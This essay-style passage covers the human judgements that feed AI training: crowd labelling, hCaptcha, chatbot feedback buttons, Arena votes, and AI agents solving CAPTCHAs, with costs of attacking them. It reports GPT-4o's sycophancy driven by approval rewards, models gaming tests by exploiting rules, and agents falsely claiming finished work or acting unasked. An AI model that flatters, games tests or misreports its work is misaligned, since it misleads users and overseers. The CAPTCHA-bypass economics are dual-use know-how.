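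The usual quality checks do little to stop this. A control question catches people who are careless, but someone who pastes it into a good model will get it right. Asking several people is less useful too, because workers who consult the same model may all repeat the same mistake. Suppose 40% of workers use one model and a company collects three answers to every question. At least two of the three will come from the model

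3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

of the time. For about a third of the questions, then, the "human" majority would really be the model's opinion.

A company that sells human answers therefore has a reason to monitor the people who give them, and this monitoring has led to a legal dispute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints on 27 October 2026 about Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance AI trainers. The complaints, filed in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under European data protection law, concern identity checks, including biometric ones, and the tracking of workers' screens. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not yet found any wrongdoing. One objection, summed up in the title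 of Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026), is that a screen can show much more than the task.

Scale AI's defence depends on consent. Google could also have relied on consent if reCAPTCHA had told people about the second word. But consent means less when refusing brings a large loss, and freelancers who depend on the platform lose their income if they refuse the monitoring.

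### Judgements from people doing something else

Several newer services resemble reCAPTCHA more closely, because they collect judgements from people who came for another reason and are not paid for them.

| Source of judgements | Who benefits | What the person is told | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha puzzles | hCaptcha, companies that buy labels, and websites | The puzzle keeps out bots | Leave the website |
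| Chatbot conversations | The developer, and users if the model improves | Training is described in policies and help pages | Change a setting, where there is one |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | The developer, and users if the model improves | Help pages explain what a click may release | Don't click |
| Votes on Arena | Arena, its paying customers, and readers of its rankings | Votes shape a public leaderboard | Don't vote, or use another chatbot |

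### hCaptcha and the market for answers

hCaptcha, which Intuition Machines launched in 2017 as a rival to reCAPTCHA, openly sold what Google kept for itself. In a post about its payments, hCaptcha (2019) called each puzzle a simple task that "provides human labor for companies building machine learning datasets". The companies bid for answers, and hCaptcha shared the proceeds with the website that had shown the puzzle. The payment was roughly

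useful answers × price per answer × fill rate

where the fill rate is the share of questions that came from paying customers. The rest were questions hCaptcha used to check visitors and calibrate its system. If a website's visitors gave 90,000 useful answers at an invented price of a tenth of a cent, and customers supplied 80% of the questions, the website would receive $72.

As in the two-word test, hCaptcha mixed questions whose answers it knew with questions whose answers it wanted. It might get only three or nine answers from one person, while paid labelling sites often demanded 95% accuracy over 50 to 100 earlier tasks. It could still use less accurate people by combining them. If two visitors are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely, then when they agree they are right

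0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%

of the time. That assumes independent mistakes, which ImageNet's Burmese cats showed to be optimistic for pictures.

hCaptcha presented the payments as fairer than reCAPTCHA. It told website owners that people who clicked on cars were training one giant company's systems for free, and promised that with hCaptcha "You get the rewards". But "you" meant the website owner. The person who clicked on the car was still unpaid, so the change moved some of the money from the operator to the website and left the critics' main complaint untouched.

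The page that hCaptcha shows to people who follow its information link explains that simple questions keep out bots and spam, but does not mention labels. hCaptcha's *Master Terms of Service*, last updated in November 2025, give a fuller account. They call a person who does a task a "Contributor" who works for a "Requester", and state that Intuition Machines owns whatever the contributor produces. They also say that contributors are never "under any obligation to complete a task", although a person who wants to log in has little choice, as with reCAPTCHA.

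hCaptcha stopped paying websites on 15 June 2023. Its *Payment Schedules (legacy)* explained that paid security plans had become the company's main focus and that the earnings programme no longer suited most people's needs. It is unclear how much labelling hCaptcha still does. *Cost-effective data labeling at scale*, an undated hCaptcha sales page, offers AI companies millions of tasks a day, and the company's 2025 terms still provide for outside requesters. But in April 2026 hCaptcha listed its products as bot detection, fraud protection and account security, with a plan for websites from $99 a month, and did not mention a labelling service.

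Labels are probably now a small part of the business, if they are still part of it at all. That fits the earlier evidence from Google's prices, which suggested that protecting a website is worth more than its visitors' answers.

### Chat logs and feedback buttons

People who use a chatbot produce useful data without being asked, such as when they rephrase a question because the answer missed the point or complain that it was wrong. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside its chatbot because the company's privacy policy did not cover the subject.

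Anthropic had trained only on chats from people who opted in, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on people's chats unless they opted out. A year later, Barrett (2026) found in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still used consumer conversations for training by default.

Refusing to contribute is easier for chatbot users than it was for reCAPTCHA users, at least at some companies. King and colleagues found ways to opt out at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though they did not think Google explained its option clearly. People who opt out can keep using the chatbot, whereas reCAPTCHA users could not ask for a test without the unknown word. But people have to know that the setting exists, and the information was so scattered that the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. Business customers' chats usually stay out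 of training unless the customers agree.

A chat can also reveal far more than a word typed into reCAPTCHA. It may contain a medical history or a draft resignation letter, and both Google and OpenAI say that people may read some conversations. In her second project for Mercor, Katya was paid to grade conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The users had supplied the conversations for free, and the article doesn't say whether they knew their chats were being graded.

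Feedback buttons collect explicit judgements. Clicking one takes about a second, and the user has already read the answer and formed an opinion of it, so von Ahn's argument about reusing existing effort applies better here than it did to reCAPTCHA's second word. The click is also optional, but it may share more than the user expects. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on the entire conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule: the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity, and may use it for training.

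Somebody who clicks thumbs down because a chatbot gave bad advice about an illness may therefore give the company the whole conversation about it. Both companies disclose this, but the natural place to do so is beside the button, where users would see it when they click.

### When approval rewarded flattery

Training on users' approval went wrong for OpenAI in April 2025, when it released a noticeably sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

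Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some invented scores show how this could happen:

| | Main reward | User approval | Total, weighted 70:30 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism of a business plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
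| Praise for the same plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest answer at 70:30 and the answer that praises the user at 50:50, although neither answer has changed. The users who clicked accurately reported that they liked being praised.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. ImageNet's original accuracy check had a similar flaw.

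OpenAI could not show that the clicks alone caused GPT-4o's sycophancy, and it also suspected the model's memory of earlier chats. It still considered the buttons useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

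Lowe's caution seems right for thumbs-up clicks on personal advice, where the pleasant answer and the useful one often differ. It is less convincing for questions like how to convert a file, because the user soon finds out whether the answer worked.

### Public votes on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a public service that collects human comparisons of AI models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before seeing the models' names. Arena combines the votes into a ranking. The arithmetic is much the same as for a reward model, except that it scores whole models instead of single responses.

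Arena invites people to "Chat, compare, vote" and to join a community that shapes the public leaderboard. Visitors therefore know they are giving judgements, and in return they can use expensive models for free. They are less likely to know about the business behind it. Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling AI developers and other firms detailed analysis based on users' feedback. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Investors put in $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

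Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. If that means at least 20 million, it earns at most about 42 cents per visitor per month, before staff and computing costs. The New York Times probably paid well under a cent for each word that reCAPTCHA transcribed. An Arena visitor's judgements may therefore be worth far more, but the visitor also gets far more in exchange than a reCAPTCHA user did.

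A large crowd of free users does not guarantee an income. 凤凰网's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp, a rival of Arena, attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs, but closed in March 2026 because too few customers wanted what it sold.

Money also gives people a reason to distort the votes. A small group of attackers could barely affect reCAPTCHA's transcripts, but every false vote counts in a ranking. Suppose voters have compared two equally good models 2,000 times and given each 1,000 votes. If somebody adds 100 false votes for one model, its share rises to 52.4%. Chance alone would seldom produce a lead that large, so the model would look better than its rival. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but an attacker may recognise a model by its style or ask it who made it.

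A ranking can also mislead even when every vote is honest. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public was different. Voters, like the people who clicked thumbs up on GPT-4o, may also reward confident or flattering answers they cannot check.

AI companies still have reasons to want these votes. In 2026 developers found that their models could score highly on standard tests by exploiting the rules, without having the ability the tests were meant to measure. Visitors to Arena keep bringing new requests, so nobody can prepare for them in the same way.

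### What models now judge, and what people still do

Developers don't usually publish the proportion of their training judgements that come from people, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of this work models have taken over, though it is clearly a good deal. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, the ideal responses it trains on come from humans "or existing models". Veselovsky and colleagues, who worried about crowd workers using language models, also called those models "remarkable data annotators". Models have made routine image labelling extremely cheap.

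Models can also supply preferences. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two responses against a list of principles and picks the less harmful one. These choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness, but people still wrote the principles and compared responses for helpfulness.

The criteria that professionals write for Mercor divide the work in a similar way. For the wine stain, an expert might award two points for testing on a hidden corner first and one for using cold water, and deduct five for recommending bleach. A model can apply this list to any number of responses. A list that takes an expert four hours at $50 an hour costs $200, or 2 cents per response if it is used to grade 10,000 responses. This is why a company can pay lawyers hundreds of dollars an hour when an ordinary image label is worth almost nothing.

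But the expert can leave important criteria off the list. If the list doesn't penalise dangerous mixtures of cleaning products, a model in training could recommend one and still get full marks. So companies also pay people to review the criteria and to read real conversations, as Katya did.

AI systems still need judgements from users too, especially now that models carry out long tasks on their own. In October 2026 Arena added a ranking of how often models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they have not done. Users are well placed to notice unrequested actions, because only they know exactly what they wanted. The other two problems are easier to miss, since a false report of success can look just like a true one until somebody checks the work.

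## What happens to the exchange when machines pass the test

Models now do much of the routine labelling that companies once needed people for. A program that labels photographs as well as a person solving a reCAPTCHA makes that person's answer less valuable, and it can also pass the test.

### Why useful answers could shorten the life of a test

Each correct answer to a CAPTCHA can also help train programs to pass the test. So the more useful reCAPTCHA's answers were as training data, the sooner machines trained on them could have solved its puzzles easily.

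For that to happen, the people who write bots needed access to the answers or to programs trained on them. Google kept the answers to itself, so they were more likely to get that access through its public products. Searles and colleagues describe attacks that used Google's image search and speech recognition against reCAPTCHA, but nobody has shown that visitors' answers trained either product.

Programs also improved by learning from data other than visitors' answers. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) adapted public software to the image grids with about 14,000 labelled pictures, most of them from a public collection. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on 20 kinds of puzzle, using pictures mostly made by an image generator. Programs would almost certainly have learned to solve the grids even if Google had discarded every visitor's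 answer.

It also matters whose programs have improved, because how much Google can gain from an answer depends on its own programs, while the test's ability to keep attackers out depends on theirs.

| | Attackers' programs fail the task | Attackers' programs pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's programs fail it | The test works and the answers are useful | Bots get in, and some of the answers are theirs |
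| Google's programs pass it | The test works but the answers add little | Bots get in and the answers add little |

Von Ahn designed reCAPTCHA for the first of these situations, in which both sets of programs fail. By 2014, Google's software could read 99.8% of reCAPTCHA's hardest text, so a typed word was probably worth little to Google even where the test still stopped a spammer.

Bots that pass also damage the labels, because anyone who answers the control question correctly gets in and has their other answer counted. Suppose 800 people and 200 bots take a test that people pass 93% of the time. If the bots pass 1% of the time, they supply 2 of the 746 accepted answers, but if they pass 92.6% of the time, they supply 185 of 929, or about a fifth. Those answers may well be right, but then Google could get them more easily by running the same program itself.

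### People against programs

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk solve about 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their accuracy with published results for programs. On distorted text, people scored 50% to 84%, depending on the design, while programs scored 99.8%. On hCaptcha, people scored 71% to 81% and programs 98%. The gap was smallest on reCAPTCHA's image grids, where people scored 81% and programs 85%.

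The comparison is a bit unfair to people. The researchers had no answer key for the distorted text, so they counted how often people who saw the same picture agreed. Ignoring capital letters raises the human range to between 73% and 93%. The programs' scores came from other papers, which had used different puzzles. In the later study of students at Irvine, Searles and colleagues put human accuracy on the image grids at 93%. By 2023, programs were clearly ahead of people on text, but the two were still close on image grids.

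A year later, Plesner and colleagues reported that their program passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, while earlier ones had managed 68% to 71%. Their experiments had 50 to 100 attempts each, and with no failures in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as low as 94%. The program also didn't get every picture right. Google often shows several puzzles before it lets anyone through, and the program needed 2.7 on average. The one person in the comparison needed 3.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

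General AI agents, which look at a screen and decide where to click, did worse at first because nobody had built them for this test. In late 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported v2 success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. GPT-5 often reasoned for so long that the puzzle timed out. By September 2026, *Robot Visions* (2026) reported that a program using free models had passed 463 of 500 real v2 sessions (92.6%). Each session used a fresh browser that was not signed in to Google, so the program had to solve the pictures and could not rely on a trusted account.

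Results on other kinds of puzzle vary much more. The table draws on Zhang and colleagues' study and three others: *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026).

| Study and puzzles | People | Best general AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025: 20 kinds | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026: two existing kinds | – | 90% to 100% |
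| Liu and colleagues, February 2026: 27 new kinds | 98.8% | Under 10% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026: ten kinds | – | 90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026: eight of these, with a check on how the agent solved them | – | 45.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026: 20 kinds | 94.1% | 69.2% |

Zhang and colleagues took their 20 kinds of puzzle from *Open CaptchaWorld*, but the individual puzzles and the controls were different, so the rise from 40% to 69% is a rough measure of progress. A small model they trained for the task reached 71.7%.

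These scores probably understate what current agents can do. Song and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Liu and colleagues tested older models. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test from November, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It used a prepared reply for Claude models that stopped to ask for permission, so caution about CAPTCHAs may keep out some agents that could solve them, though an attacker can pick a program that doesn't ask.

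People still outperform agents on the 27 new kinds of puzzle, which separate the two better than other tests do. The puzzles require skills such as following a moving object or keeping a count over several steps. But a computer generates nearly all of them together with their answers, so the operator learns nothing new from a visitor's solution and can't use it to label data.

Song and colleagues' check on how a puzzle was solved also worked. It accepted a right answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the task, and it cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the same eight kinds of puzzle from 88% to 24%. A visitor's behaviour can evidently reveal more than the answer does, provided that honest people pass the same check.

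### From answers to evidence about the visitor

Google had been moving in this direction since 2014. In v2, a visitor's history already had a large effect on how many puzzles they had to solve. Plesner and colleagues' program was given an average of 8.4 puzzles in a browser with no history and 2.7 in one with a real person's cookies and browsing record.

In reCAPTCHA v3, Google relies only on evidence it collects about visitors and gives each one a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means very probably human. The score can depend on how they move the cursor, scroll and type, on their browser, device and internet address, and on any Google cookies they have. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), most websites use 0.5 as the threshold.

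A website can also combine scores with puzzles. Google's *Fraud Defense release notes* record that since October 2025 owners have been able to set the score below which a visitor gets a puzzle, and the puzzle's difficulty. On sites that use this option, visitors see a puzzle because of the owner's settings, which makes it harder to argue that Google is showing it to collect labels.

In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026) wrote in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that "silent background verification" would replace puzzles for most users. Website owners can also admit some AI agents, such as shopping assistants, so visitors no longer always have to be human.

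If the software flags possible fraud, the website can ask the visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Google describes this on its help page as an experimental preview. An Android phone must have version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, background software that comes with most Android phones. An iPhone or iPad needs version 15 or later of its operating system, and some older ones also need a reCAPTCHA app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the page from October 2025 that already listed the Play Services requirement, six months before Google announced the QR code.

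By July 2026 Google was also testing a check in which visitors make gestures in front of a camera. According to its *Hand gesture verification*, Google analyses one or more videos and extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand.

| Check | What the visitor does | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Types two words | A reading of an unknown word |
| v2 image grid | Picks out pictures | Possible labels, with behaviour and cookies |
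| v3 | Nothing extra | Behaviour, details of the browser and device, and any Google cookies |
| QR code | Scans a code with a phone | Evidence that the visitor has a compatible phone |
| Hand gesture | Moves a hand in front of a camera | Video, from which it extracts 21 points |

Visitors do less work in v3 than they did in v1, but they give up more information about themselves. Google can use data about their behaviour, such as how they scroll, to improve its bot detection, but not to fill in missing words in a newspaper archive.

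### Objections to the new checks

Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) objected that the camera used for the check can also see a face or documents on a desk, and that Google had not said it would process the video on the visitor's own device. Google says in its documentation that it never records sound, doesn't link the video to anyone's identity, deletes it after the check and uses it for nothing else.

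That promise covers videos and images but not the 21 points. The documentation also says that Google stores the information it collects under its Privacy Policy, which led McNeal (2026), in *Google wants you to prove you're human*, to doubt that Google keeps nothing. The reference to that policy is odd because Google had told website owners that it would stop applying to reCAPTCHA in April. Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification* reports a firmer commitment by Google not to reuse the points for training or any other purpose. Google should put that commitment in the documentation.

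Google's more general answer on privacy is that it has changed its legal role. On its product page, *The trust platform for the agentic web*, Google tells businesses that the change gives them "direct control over user data". This answers the website's owner, but a visitor who objects to the camera still has to trust both the owner and Google.

Some people can't use the QR code check because they have no smartphone or have chosen a version of Android without Google's software, such as GrapheneOS. The check requires Google Play Services, and Android Authority warned that this would make the web much harder to use on phones without it. Google says on its help page that anyone who can't complete the phone check can press a button for a visual or audio challenge instead. It offers the same alternatives to the hand gesture.

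This improves access but does little for security, since a bot can ask for the visual challenge too. If Google removed that option, it would shut out people as well as bots. Plesner and colleagues had already noticed this problem with v3, which may lock out a person with too little browsing history unless the website falls back on v2.

A more basic weakness of the hand check is that testers have already beaten the trial version, as James (2026) reported in July (*Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*).

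### Does v2 still protect a website?

Searles and colleagues claim that v2 offers practically no security, based partly on a 2016 attack that passed the checkbox every time, more than 50,000 times a day from one internet address. Google has had ten years to respond to that attack, but the 2024 and 2026 results on image grids also support the claim.

The best defence of v2 is that a test can be useful without stopping every bot, as long as it makes attacks too expensive. Rijo describes this as the original purpose of CAPTCHAs, and Zhen uses the same argument for the QR code, which Google designed to make automated fraud "economically unviable". An attack is worthwhile only if

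value of getting in once > cost of one attempt ÷ chance of passing

and v2 still adds something to the cost. According to Rijo, one solving service charges $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand v2 tests, or 0.1 to 0.3 cents each, and uses human workers when its software fails.

What that price deters depends on the attack:

- A tout who expects to make $20 on a concert ticket will not notice 0.3 cents.
- A spammer who earns a dollar from every 10,000 comments makes 0.01 cents on each, so paying even 0.1 cents would ruin the business.
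- The group that rigged Time's poll in 2009 would have had to pay between $10,000 and $29,900 for 10 million votes, which is a lot for a prank.

So "no security" is too strong for high-volume abuse that earns little per attempt, such as spam, but about right for anything worth more than a few cents. Free models are weakening even the protection against spam. *Robot Visions* reports that an earlier AI agent cost 2.4 cents per test, more than the solving service charges. The paper's own program had no model fees, though an attacker would still have to pay for computers and internet connections.

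A harder puzzle would not help much, because attackers can hire people to solve it. An image puzzle takes 10.4 seconds, which would cost about 0.6 cents at $2 an hour, roughly the median wage Hara and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. Even a puzzle no program could solve would therefore add at most roughly 0.6 cents per puzzle to the cost of an attack. A phone check could add more. For example, if Google let a $50 phone pass 1,000 checks before treating it as suspicious (both figures are invented), each check would cost an attacker 5 cents.

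The average v2 session took 3.53 seconds, which is worth about 0.7 cents at the American minimum wage. The time an honest visitor loses is therefore worth more than twice what an attacker pays the solving service. The test could still be worthwhile for a website under heavy attack, but it isn't for a small site that bots rarely visit.

Websites now have alternatives that take less of people's time. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced a free replacement called Turnstile in 2022. Rijo reports Cloudflare's claim that the average time in a challenge fell from 32 seconds to about one. Anubis, released in 2025, makes the visitor's computer do a short calculation before granting access. Neither requires anyone to label a picture. Von Ahn's argument that people had to make the effort anyway is much weaker now that websites can use these instead.

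A large website could settle the dispute over v2 by switching the puzzles off for a random half of its suspicious visitors and comparing how many fake accounts each half creates. Zhen reports that Fraud Defense cut account takeovers by 51% on average, but that figure covers the whole product, so it does not show what the puzzles contributed.

### What kind of label could still pay for access

A website can grant entry in exchange for a label only while people do the task better than any program an attacker can cheaply use. The website must also be able to check the answer, and the task must be short enough that visitors don't leave. Reading damaged print met all three conditions in 2007.

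Most of the judgements that AI companies now want from people would not work as a test for telling humans from machines. A visitor to a website can quickly say which of two chatbot replies they prefer, but a program could choose at random and the website couldn't mark its answer wrong. The website could add pairs where nearly everyone agrees, but a language model would usually get those right too. A lawyer's criteria for a good contract may be better than a model's, but they take hours to write and most visitors couldn't write them.

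An operator could separate the two jobs by using one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles to keep out bots and then showing a photograph it wanted labelled. This would probably produce good labels for a while. But the visitor would already have proved that they were human, so labelling the photograph would be extra work that added nothing to security.
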